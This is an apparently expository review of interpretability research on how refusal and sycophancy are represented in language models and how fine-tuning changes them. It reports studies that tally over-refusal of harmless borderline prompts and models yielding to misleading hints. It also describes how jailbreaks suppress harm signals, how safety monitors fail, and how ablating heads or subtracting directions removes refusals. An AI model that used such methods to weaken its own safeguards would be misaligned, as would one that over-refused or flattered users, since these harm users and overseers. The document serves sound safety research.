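The refusal direction compares two kinds of prompt in one model, while the activation difference Δ(x) compares two models on one prompt. If r_ref and r_ft come from the same prompts, layer and token, the two are related by

r_ft − r_ref = E[Δ | harmful] − E[Δ | harmless]

A constant offset adds c to both averages on the right, so it cancels and r stays the same. A gate that adds v only on harmful prompts changes r by v. Finding a refusal direction in a fine-tuned model is therefore no evidence for or against an offset. But if r differs between the two models, fine-tuning did not simply add one vector to every prompt's state at that layer. (An offset added several layers earlier could still be the cause.)

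### What high accuracy shows

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, shows that a perfect probe score can mean little. The study trained probes to distinguish 24 prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, from 24 control prompts. The probes classified their training prompts with 100% accuracy at every layer tested in all nine models. Probes that distinguished food from technology did equally well. In Qwen3-8B, probes trained on randomly shuffled labels also reached 100% from layer 3 onward.

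This happens because the probe has far more weights than there are prompts to fit. Each state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so fitting 48 labels means solving 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless some states are linear combinations of others, a solution exists for any labels. For example, if two prompts have states (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights w = (1, −1) label the first positive and the second negative, and w = (−1, 1) does the reverse.

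Accuracy on prompts left out of training is more informative. When Frank repeatedly trained probes on five sixths of the prompts and tested them on the rest, accuracy fell to about 50% with shuffled labels but was 73 to 100% with the real ones. A separate, stricter test left out a whole topic at a time, so a probe trained on topics such as Tibet and Xinjiang had to classify prompts about Tiananmen. Accuracy at the best layer was 93.8% to 100% across the eight models tested.

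These percentages come from few prompts. A single mistake among eight prompts about Xinjiang would give the 97.9% for Qwen3-8B. Frank also chose the best layer after seeing the results. In GLM-4-9B, accuracy was 94.8% at the best layer but averaged 78.8% over a band of middle and later layers. Since the controls were about other subjects, a probe that recognised references to China might also have passed.

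Even so, the models clearly have some general information about these topics, and they use it very differently. The table shows four of the models. Human reviewers classified 32 answers from each model to Chinese-language questions, and one answer could fall into several categories.

| Model | Probe accuracy, unseen topics | Accurate answers | Propaganda | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% |
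| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% |

Probe accuracy doesn't predict which model gives accurate answers. Frank concludes that detecting a topic is easy and that training after pretraining determines how the model responds to it. The first claim follows from the probe results. The second is plausible, but these models come from four laboratories and differ in much more than their later training. Testing it would require comparing one model before and after fine-tuning.

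A probe can also classify unseen prompts correctly by using their wording. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace computed harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. The directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so particular words probably sufficed to tell them apart.

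Maruyama and Pace then tested the directions on matched prompts, in which the harmless version kept the structure of the harmful one. The untrained model scored near chance on these. Paraphrasing the harmless versions brought back some of the high early scores, presumably because the two groups again differed in style. Running the probe on an untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control, because anything the probe can read there comes from the text and not from what the model has learned.

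### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent either harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) distinguishes harm from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful requests had states closer to those of other harmful requests, but at the last template token before the answer, their states were closer to those of other accepted requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a harmfulness direction from the instruction token and a refusal direction from the template token. They measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2.

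That low cosine could be partly due to reading the directions at different tokens. A steering experiment gives better evidence. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so Zhao and colleagues designed a question on which the two directions should have opposite effects. They followed a harmless request with a question asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

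This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request. The refusal direction may do something shallower. "No" is a negative word, and in the LessWrong forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers accepted that the direction may make words of refusal more likely without the model actually deciding to decline.

They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harmfulness signal stayed largely the same. This suggests that the training mostly changed how the models responded to harm rather than their ability to recognise it. Safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, might still improve recognition.

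Later work suggests that the two signals are less independent than this implies. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured both directions as Zhao and colleagues had, and expressed the readings in standard deviations of the scores on 10,000 benign prompts. On the refusal direction, requests the model answered scored 2.5 to 3.1, and those it refused scored 6.3 to 8.3. The harmfulness direction separated the two groups in the same way. If it measured harm alone, harmful requests should score about the same whether or not the model refused them.

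Explicit wording could explain part of this. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites Karne's finding that monitors flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne's explanation is that explicitness drives both the flag and the refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) can suppress the harmfulness signal as well as the refusal signal before the model starts its answer. A study should therefore measure both signals on harmful requests that are equally explicit.

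### Many refusal directions with one effect

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, for example because a request is incomplete or needs an ability they lack. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

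Despite this, steering more strongly with any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more harmful requests and more benign ones, and the trade-off between the two was nearly the same for every direction. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal, with some producing a statement of policy and others a request for missing information. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues traced the common effect to a core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, and found further latents specific to a style or subject.

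The cosines may exaggerate how different the directions are, because each direction came from only 32 prompts of each kind. Frank found that small samples can make such comparisons badly misleading. In one model, the cosine between the political direction and a safety direction fell from 0.83 to 0.06 when the safety direction was computed from 120 pairs of prompts instead of 8. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. However, Joad and colleagues checked the stability of their directions on separate samples where they had enough data. The directions also formed sensible groups, with safety refusals closer to each other than to refusals of incomplete requests.

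Because steering adds a vector to every prompt, it can't show which prompts would produce that vector in normal use. A model could have 11 separate gates that all lead to the same refusal behaviour, and steering would make them look like a single control.

### Separating a shift from a widening gap

To find out what fine-tuning changed, the investigator should run one probe, with w and b fixed, on both the reference model and the fine-tuned model. The change in a prompt's score is then

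p_ft(x) − p_ref(x) = wᵀΔ(x)

which measures how far fine-tuning moved the state along the probe's direction. The investigator compares this change on harmful prompts, harmless prompts and borderline ones. Borderline prompts are harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process.

Suppose a model refuses when its score passes 6. The table shows average scores before fine-tuning and after three possible changes:

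| | Harmless | Borderline | Harmful | Gap, harmful minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Shift: add 2 to every score | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Gate: add 2 on harmful prompts only | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Stretch: multiply every score by 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 7 | 5.6 |

All three fine-tuned models refuse typical harmful prompts and answer the others, but their scores differ. The constant offset moves all three groups equally, so the gap stays at 4. The gate widens the gap to 6. The stretch also widens it, as would happen if fine-tuning strengthened the reference model's existing response to harm.

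Borderline prompts help distinguish the gate from the stretch. The gate leaves their average score unchanged, while the stretch raises it by 1.2. Averages can hide a gate that opens on only some harmful prompts, so it is better to plot each prompt's change against its score in the reference model. A shift gives a flat line, a stretch gives a sloping line, and a sharp gate gives two separate levels.

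Training a new probe on each model would hide the shift. The midpoint between harmless and harmful scores is 3 in the reference model and 5 after the shift, so the new probe's threshold would be 2 higher and its accuracy would be the same. Accuracy can also fail to reveal the gate, because if the reference probe already classifies every prompt correctly, a wider gap between harmless and harmful scores can't make it more accurate.

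Measuring each model's scores relative to its own average on benign prompts hides an offset in the same way, because the offset moves that average too. Both models' scores need the same zero point and unit, which can come from the reference model. The spread of scores within each group also matters. If the gap between harmful and harmless prompts grows from 4 to 6 while the spread grows from 1 to 1.5, the two groups are no easier to tell apart than before.

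A probe from the reference model can also miss a gate that writes in a new direction. Suppose harmful and harmless states in the reference model differ by (4, 0), and fine-tuning adds (0, 4) on harmful prompts only. This change has no component along the reference direction. In the fine-tuned model the states differ by (4, 4), and along that direction harmful prompts move by about 2.8 while harmless ones do not move. But a direction taken from the fine-tuned model is fitted to that model's states on the prompts used to find it, which biases the result towards a wider gap in that model. The investigator should therefore report both directions and measure the changes on new prompts.

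The comparison is most useful at both of Zhao and colleagues' token positions. If the harmfulness gap stays the same and the refusal gap widens, fine-tuning probably strengthened the link from recognising harm to refusing, and activation patching can then help find the components that form this link. A direction for an unrelated property, such as food versus technology, is a good control, because if the gap along it widens just as much, the change isn't specific to harm.

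### Whether the training method changes the refusal direction

A constant offset leaves the refusal direction r unchanged, so comparing r before and after fine-tuning partly tests for such an offset. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base Llama 3.1 8B with a supervised fine-tuned version and the finished Instruct model. The direction that separates true from false statements stayed very similar. A truthfulness probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the other two models as their own probes, with differences below 4 percentage points on six datasets.

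The base model's refusal direction, by contrast, had a very low cosine similarity with the directions in both fine-tuned models. Du and colleagues also added each direction to the models' states and counted how many harmless prompts the models then refused:

| Model steered | Base direction | Supervised direction | Instruct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59% | not reported | not reported |
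| Supervised fine-tuning | 85% | 100% | not reported |
| Instruct | 8% | 98% | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's direction transfers poorly, which is true for the Instruct model, but 85% in the supervised model is a substantial effect. They added each vector at its original length, so the 8% may be partly because the vector was too short for the Instruct model. They also chose the most effective layer and token for each direction, and the formula for r_ft − r_ref applies only if the layer and token are the same in both models.

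Maruyama and Pace avoided that problem by using one layer throughout. In Olmo, the harmfulness direction changed most between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, then changed little through DPO and the final stage. This counts against a pure offset at that layer. However, the change was nearly identical for all seven kinds of harm they studied, and they suspect it reflects a general reorganisation of the model's activations. The truthfulness direction stayed stable in Llama, which makes that explanation less likely, though Llama is a different model.

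Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compare training methods most directly, in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained each of three base models in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, needs no reference model during training. They computed each refusal direction from 256 pairs of prompts.

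In all three models, every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO gave the most similar directions. In the later layers of Gemma 2 9B, for example, the cosine similarity between them fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. Training on reasoning gave a more distinct direction. In Llama and Qwen, it also made the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the size of the activations, rise gradually through the network, whereas with the other two methods the gap peaked in the middle-to-late layers.

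If each method had only added a constant at a given layer, all three would have kept the base model's direction there. The results are therefore fairly strong evidence against a pure offset for any of the three methods. They are weaker evidence that the training method causes the differences in direction, because ORPO had a different training set, with 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000. Also, in a model trained to reason first, the state at the start of the answer may reflect preparing to reason as much as deciding to refuse. Repeating each method with other random seeds would show how much the direction varies by chance.

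Nguyen and colleagues also measured behaviour. The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful requests, many of them disguised, that the model failed to refuse. The second is the percentage of borderline but harmless prompts that it refused.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 / 6 | 72 / 0.4 | 33 / 17 |
| Supervised | 34 / 60 | 31 / 36 | 7 / 62 |
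| Supervised, with reasoning | 7 / 43 | 8 / 0.8 | 4 / 24 |
| ORPO | 1 / 34 | 0 / 32 | 4 / 32 |

In Gemma, ordinary supervised fine-tuning increased refusals of both harmful and borderline prompts, as a shift would. Training with reasoning made the model refuse more harmful prompts but barely changed its response to borderline ones, which looks more like a widening gap between the two. The same method made Llama refuse 43% of borderline prompts, so the method alone doesn't produce this pattern. Nguyen and colleagues detected refusals of borderline prompts by matching stock phrases, which may work less well on answers that begin with reasoning. Measuring the change in projection on the same prompts would show whether Gemma's two versions differ in this way.

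## Finding a gate by swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching tests whether a component affects a model's output. An investigator records the component's activation on one prompt, inserts it while the model processes another prompt, and measures how the output changes. A probe can't replace this test because it can detect information that the model doesn't use.

Swapping a head's output between prompts can detect a gate but not a constant offset. An offset adds the same vector to the head's output on both prompts, so it cancels when one output replaces the other, as it does when activations are subtracted to compute the refusal direction. If the swap changes the model's output, the head's contribution depends on the prompt, but if nothing changes, fine-tuning may still have added an offset.

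The choice of matched prompt determines what the swap tests, and *Information Flow Routes* (2024) warns that results vary with this choice. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank used 120 pairs on topics politically sensitive in China. One pair matches a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 with the same question about the Berlin Wall. Another 120 pairs match harmful requests with harmless ones of similar structure.

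### Four steps from attribution to knockout

The first of the four steps in Frank's procedure is attribution, which measures how strongly each component pushes the model's output towards refusal. Frank projects the vector each component adds to the residual stream onto a direction from the ordinary answer's first token to a set of refusal tokens. The score is the projection for the sensitive prompt minus the projection for the matched prompt. Attribution takes little enough compute to run on every head, and it finds the components that write refusal directly. But it is not a causal test, and it gives a low score to any head that works mainly by influencing later heads.

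The second step changes a head's output along one direction. Frank takes the average difference between the model's states on sensitive and matched prompts, and finds the direction in each head's activation that best reproduces it. The intervention subtracts five times the head's component along that direction, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. If this changes the model's output, the head can influence the output through this direction, but perhaps only when the component has values it never takes in normal use.

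To measure the effect, Frank has the model write a short answer to the matched prompt, then calculates that answer's average negative log-probability per token, ℓ, after the sensitive prompt. If an intervention lowers ℓ, the ordinary answer has become more likely.

The third step swaps a head's activations between the sensitive prompt s and the matched prompt m, in both directions:

gap = ℓ(s) − ℓ(m)

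necessity = ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with the head's activation from m)

sufficiency = ℓ(m, with the head's activation from s) − ℓ(m)

Suppose ℓ is 3 after the sensitive prompt and 1 after the matched one, a gap of 2. If inserting the matched prompt's activation lowers ℓ from 3 to 2.8, necessity is 0.2, or 10% of the gap. If the reverse swap raises ℓ from 1 to 1.1, sufficiency is 0.1, or 5% of the gap. Despite the name, positive sufficiency means only that the head moves the output in the expected direction, not that it can produce a refusal alone. Frank treats a head with both effects as a possible trigger, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency as a possible amplifier of a signal that began elsewhere.

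Swapping one head's activations can miss a mechanism that has backups. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives the example of a majority vote among identical voters. If five heads all push the model towards refusal and three are enough to cause it, changing any one of them has no effect, even though all five take part.

In the last step, knockout, Frank sets the candidate's output to zero and repeats the attribution for later heads. If they now push less towards refusal, they depended on the candidate. The first two steps can't show this, because two heads may respond to the same earlier signal. However, zero may be far from the head's normal outputs, so some of the change may come from the abnormal value itself. For this reason, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) replaces a neuron's activation with its average on safe prompts.

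### Candidate gates in three models

Frank ran all four steps on Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In the table, L17.H17 means head 17 in layer 17, and necessity and sufficiency are percentages of the gap.

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate gate | L17.H17 | L13.H7 | L13.H2 |
| Necessity | 1.13% | 3.37% | 8.45% |
| Sufficiency | 0.34% | 3.31% | 1.34% |
| Strongest head in the second step | L22.H7 | L13.H7 | L13.H2 |
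| Later heads weakened by knockout | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

In Qwen, attribution alone would have missed the candidate, L17.H17, which supplied less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal and ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads. It ranked sixth in the second step, which used a smaller set of 24 pairs. Frank then swapped the ten highest-ranked heads from that step, and L17.H17 had the strongest combination of necessity and sufficiency.

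That combination is very unlikely to be noise. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the results for each pair 10,000 times, and no run produced a value as large. But L17.H17 is only the best of the ten heads Frank swapped, and a stronger trigger could exist among the other 1,142.

The head's attention pattern suggests that it responds to content. On sensitive prompts the head attends mostly to the politically relevant word, while on matched prompts it attends to punctuation. Its location is also plausible, just after the layers where the model's signal for sensitive content forms.

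Knocking out the gate weakened five of the six heads, but the 95% intervals for two of those five only just exclude zero. The sixth head, L22.H6, pushed harder towards refusal after the knockout, which cancelled about 30% of the combined fall in the other five. In Phi, the head that pushed harder was L16.H13, which Frank identifies as the top amplifier. If the gate simply switched the amplifiers on, removing it should have weakened that head most.

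A control on 20 pairs tested how much of the weakening is specific to the gate. Removing L17.H17 reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. The largest reduction for any random head was 7.7%. The gate therefore had a larger effect than any of the random heads, but over a third of that effect would be expected from removing an arbitrary head.

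Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. In Qwen, MLPs contributed about 23% of the direct push across all topics and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. By another internal measure, swapping the most important MLP layers had a larger effect than swapping the gate. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which attention detects harm and later MLPs produce the refusal.

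Frank also screened nine other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but skipped the knockout step. The selected heads had necessities of 1.0% to 4.7%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the screen selected a head in layer 13 when it used 16 pairs but one in layer 27 when it used 120, so a larger sample may identify a different gate than a small one.

### How large the effects are

L17.H17's necessity of 1.13% is small, but it is about 13 times the 0.09% that each of Qwen's 1,152 heads would account for if they all had equal shares of the gap. The candidate has about 26 times an equal share in Phi, which has 768 heads, and 18 times in Gemma, which has 208. These comparisons are rough because the effects of separate heads don't simply add up, but much of the difference between 1.13% in Qwen and 8.45% in Gemma may reflect the number of heads.

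The absolute effect is small too. Frank's figures for Qwen imply a gap of about 4.9 in ℓ, so each token of the ordinary answer is on average about 140 times less likely after the sensitive prompt. Swapping the gate makes each token only about 6% more likely.

The gap also includes more than refusal. Even without refusal, an answer about the Berlin Wall is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen Square because it is about the wrong event. This mismatch could inflate the total against which Frank measures a gate, making a real gate look less important. It could also make a head that carries topic information look like a gate.

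This is a particular concern for Qwen because it answers most of the political questions. In one run, an automated check found 9 refusals in 120 answers, while two human raters counted 22 and 44. The model consistently refused only one of the 15 topics, Tiananmen. The Qwen result is therefore better evidence that the head responds to political content than that it controls refusal.

Swapping in an activation from an unrelated sensitive prompt could help separate these explanations. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses this kind of control, with a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different words. For Qwen, the investigator could insert the head's activation from a question about Tibet into the run on the Berlin Wall. If that activation worked as well as the one from the Tiananmen question, the head would be carrying something more general than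 the topic.

Swapping groups of heads gives larger effects. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, used pairs of prompts that differed by one word, such as "bomb" and "model". They identified detection heads, which pay more attention to the harmful word than to its replacement, and refusal heads, which write towards refusal while the model answers. They then swapped only the detection heads' outputs and measured how much the refusal heads' contribution changed.

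In five of six models, inserting the neutral outputs into the harmful run removed 20 to 35% of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution, and inserting the harmful outputs into the neutral run reproduced 39 to 71% of it. In Llama 3, the figures were 0.7% and 18%. These percentages aren't comparable with Frank's because they measure the effect on later heads, not on the answer. But they are stronger evidence that refusal depends on earlier detection, since the swap left everything before the detection heads unchanged.

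The difference between the two directions suggests redundancy. If several components can detect harm, removing the signal from some of them leaves the others working, while adding the signal to a neutral prompt can be enough to start the response. L17.H17 in Qwen is instead more necessary than sufficient, which would fit a component that also depends on other signals.

### A localised trigger and distributed control

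An intervention can affect later heads, or the probability of a fixed answer, without changing what the model writes. Frank tested this in Phi with 120 harmful requests, intervening on different groups of heads while the model answered. Human raters, who didn't know which intervention had produced each answer, scored 33 answers per condition.

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Answers that refused |
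|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The candidate gate, L13.H7 | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| An earlier selection of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Changing the gate alone had no clear effect on refusals, and neither did changing a group within one layer. With only 33 answers, Frank can't rule out that changing the single gate reduces refusals by up to 15 percentage points. Changing ten heads across layers cut refusals by 76 points, with an interval of 56 to 87. Changing the group of 26 cut them by less, so the choice of heads matters more than the number changed.

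This is good evidence that no single head controls refusal in Phi. It is weaker evidence that the ten heads form a dedicated refusal mechanism, because the experiment didn't include ten randomly chosen heads for comparison. The raters also recorded only whether the model refused, so the answers that weren't refusals may not have been useful.

The internal measures didn't predict behaviour well. In Phi, Frank compared changes in refusal with changes in the model's state along a direction that separates sensitive from matched prompts. The correlation was 0.43 across all conditions but −0.09 within conditions, so the measure couldn't predict which prompts would stop producing refusals. In Gemma, whose candidate gate had the highest necessity, changing whole bands of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30.

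No comparable test has removed L17.H17 from Qwen and counted refusals. Frank did change the residual stream just before the gate, by subtracting the direction that separates sensitive from matched prompts. When the subtraction was strong enough, refusals of the eight Tiananmen questions fell from 100% to zero. The signal available to the gate can therefore control refusal on that topic. Together with the Phi results, this suggests that many components use a shared signal, so removing one of them has little effect but removing the signal has a large one.

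So the gate in this sense is a localised trigger, but control of the behaviour is distributed. In the notation Δ(x) = g(x)v, an investigator shouldn't expect to find a single head that computes g(x) and that, if removed, would set Δ(x) to zero.

### Did fine-tuning install the gate?

Frank examined all three models only after they had finished training. Their heads respond differently to sensitive and matched prompts, but those differences may have existed before any safety training.

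Settling this requires running the same swaps on the reference model, with the same prompts and the same fixed answers. If a(s) and a(m) are a head's outputs on the sensitive and matched prompts, fine-tuning changes the difference between them by

[a_ft(s) − a_ft(m)] − [a_ref(s) − a_ref(m)] = Δ_a(s) − Δ_a(m)

Here Δ_a is the fine-tuned head's output minus the reference head's output on the same prompt. A constant offset cancels here too. The investigator should compare the effects of the swaps as well as the outputs:

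| Head's response to the sensitive prompt | Effect of swapping the head | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New or stronger after fine-tuning | Larger after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning built or strengthened the gate |
| Unchanged | Larger after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning changed how later components use an existing gate |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The gate predates fine-tuning |

Even the first result wouldn't prove that fine-tuning changed the head itself, because it may have changed only the head's input. Repeating the swaps at earlier layers would show where the difference begins.

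The closest published comparison uses very small models. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned each model to refuse one of the two tasks, and swapped activations between matched prompts before and after fine-tuning.

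The order of pretraining determined where refusal appeared. When the model had learned both tasks together, both relied on attention in the second layer, and after fine-tuning the same attention pathway triggered refusal. Early in fine-tuning, these models also refused the permitted task. When one task had dominated early pretraining, the tasks used more separate components, refusal used those components too, and the model rarely refused the wrong task. This is clear evidence that fine-tuning can attach refusal to an existing gate. But the model had only two tasks and a single refusal token, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in a large language model.

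*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) reports something similar in a Llama model fine-tuned to recognise malicious commands. Patching a route from one head in the first layer to three heads in layer 12 removed about 77% of the average margin between malicious and benign, though it changed the final prediction on only 30% of pairs. The paper compares this model with the original Llama and concludes that the route was inherited and that fine-tuning changed how the model used it. The task was classification, so the result may not carry over to refusal.

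The evidence is less direct for refusal in larger models. Arditi and colleagues found that the base model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts already differ along the chat model's refusal direction, much as they do after chat training. Chat training therefore doesn't need to create a completely new detector, but this doesn't show that the base model uses the direction to refuse.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model in three ways, then patched activations in the resulting models. In Llama, the most influential component after ordinary supervised fine-tuning was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was an MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread across several MLPs. Since the models started from the same base, these differences must have arisen during fine-tuning. However,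 the component-level comparison didn't include the base model, so it can't show which parts of the mechanism existed before fine-tuning.

Another approach is to copy activations from a fine-tuned model into its reference model while both process the same text. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with three models before and after DPO. At every token, they replaced the activations of about 20,000 MLP neurons, 3 to 6% of the total, with those from the DPO model. On one set of harmful prompts, this closed 81% to 102% of the gap in safety scores, while replacing random neurons had no effect.

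The researchers' training method could only multiply each MLP neuron's activation by a fixed factor, so DPO made the models safer without creating new neurons or changing what existing ones detect. But swapping activations can't distinguish an offset from a gate, because turning up a neuron adds an offset if the neuron is active on every prompt and strengthens a gate if it responds only to harm. To tell which occurred, the researchers would need to compare the transferred changes on matched harmless prompts.

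Yu and colleagues tracked the small sets of refusal neurons they found in base models. As safety training of Llama continued, the overlap between sets at consecutive checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%, and the later sets overlapped with the base model's by about 60%. Each search started from the previous result, which makes overlap more likely, so the 60% is a poor measure of how much the trained model inherited from the base model.

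They also tried training only the neurons in the base model's set. Averaged over four runs, harmful requests succeeded 5% of the time in Llama, compared with 20% when they trained an equal number of random neurons. The advantage was smaller in Qwen (11% compared with 20%) and Mistral (5% compared with 13%). Training existing refusal neurons is therefore a good way to add safety, although ordinary fine-tuning can use other neurons.

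*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) restores some of a fine-tuned model's weights to their base values. Restoring 2% of the parameters in a 1-billion-parameter model, or 1% in an 8-billion-parameter one, removed refusal about as well as standard methods, so refusal depended on the changes fine-tuning had made to those weights. Those changes could have built a gate, strengthened one, or connected an existing one to refusal.

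Developers have already released the checkpoints needed for a better test. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 32B refused 9% of culturally sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 19% after DPO and 36% after reinforcement learning. Running Frank's swaps at each stage, on the questions that the model began to refuse, would show whether the same heads had responded to those questions before the refusals began.

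## A worked case of models that follow misleading hints

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, which is a form of sycophancy. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues studied this by swapping activations between matched prompts, adding a constant vector to a base model, and comparing successive checkpoints of the same model.

They used multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint towards a wrong option. The hint took one of four forms:

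- The user says "I think the answer is B."
- A fake earlier turn shows the model choosing B.
- The prompt includes an irrelevant fact about B.
- The same question appears earlier in the prompt with B marked as correct.

A flip is a question that the model gets right without the hint but answers with the hinted option when given the hint. The flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of questions the model gets right without the hint. Susceptibility is how much the hint raises the probability of the hinted option, so it also captures shifts too small to change the answer. Several experiments use a looser measure, the hint-following rate, which is the share of all hinted prompts on which the model picks the hinted option. It includes questions that the model gets wrong even without the hint.

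The Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 model families have public checkpoints from every stage of training, so an investigator can use the checkpoint before each stage as the reference model for that stage. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 starts from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. OLMo-2 goes through the same stages at three sizes.

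### Why chat format misleads

The obvious first step is to give the base and tuned models the same chat-format prompts. Gupta and colleagues also gave both models the questions as plain text. The table shows flip rates on questions that both models got right without the hint:

| Model | Chat: base | Chat: tuned | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
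| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 37% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 19% | 77% | 33% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 14% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20% | 15% | 25% | 8% |

In chat format, tuning seems to add the habit of following misleading hints in the first four models. In plain text, the habit decreases after tuning in Gemma 2 9B and Llama and does not change significantly in Gemma 2 2B. The increase remains only in OLMo-2, and it is no longer significant if the researchers score the text the model writes instead of its letter probabilities.

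The first four base models answer only 11 to 16% of these questions correctly in chat format, so the comparison uses 31 to 51 questions per model. This gives the base model few chances to flip.

An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used chat-format prompts and reached the opposite conclusion, that alignment tuning largely shapes the habit of following misleading hints. It counted 11 flips in the Llama base model and about 5,950 in the tuned one. A shortage of correct answers to flip can't fully explain the base model's low count, because the model also resisted the hint 3,162 times. One possible explanation is that a base model in an unfamiliar format favours certain letters whatever the question says, so it gets some questions right by luck and ignores the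 hint.

Starting the assistant's turn with "Answer:" solves the format problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 checkpoints, including Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, and the base models then nearly always gave a letter in chat format. The paper found that the chat template "neither creates nor removes" the habit of following misleading hints.

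A lower flip rate doesn't show that a hint has less influence either. Before showing the hint, Yao and colleagues measured the model's lead, which is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the hinted option. They define the push as how much the hint reduces this lead. An answer can flip to the hinted option only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a push of 2 can flip an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 5. Later training made the typical lead about 2 to 20 times larger, so the tuned models flipped less even though hints didn't push them less. The lower flip rates in plain text are therefore weak evidence that tuning weakened the mechanism.

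Smaller differences in format can also distort a comparison. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) moved the instruction about answer format out of the user's objection and into the original question. On the same 36 questions, one small Qwen model then gave in to the objection 19 percentage points more often, and another gave in 8 points less often.

### The same heads before and after tuning

To find the attention heads that make the models follow misleading hints, Gupta and colleagues replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on the prompt without the hint. They ranked heads by how many flips each one reversed, then patched the top eight together on held-out flips. This reversed 92% of flips in Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure is slightly inflated because a fifth of its held-out flips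 had also been used to select the heads. In Qwen2.5 14B, the effect was spread across more heads, and patching eight reversed only 44%.

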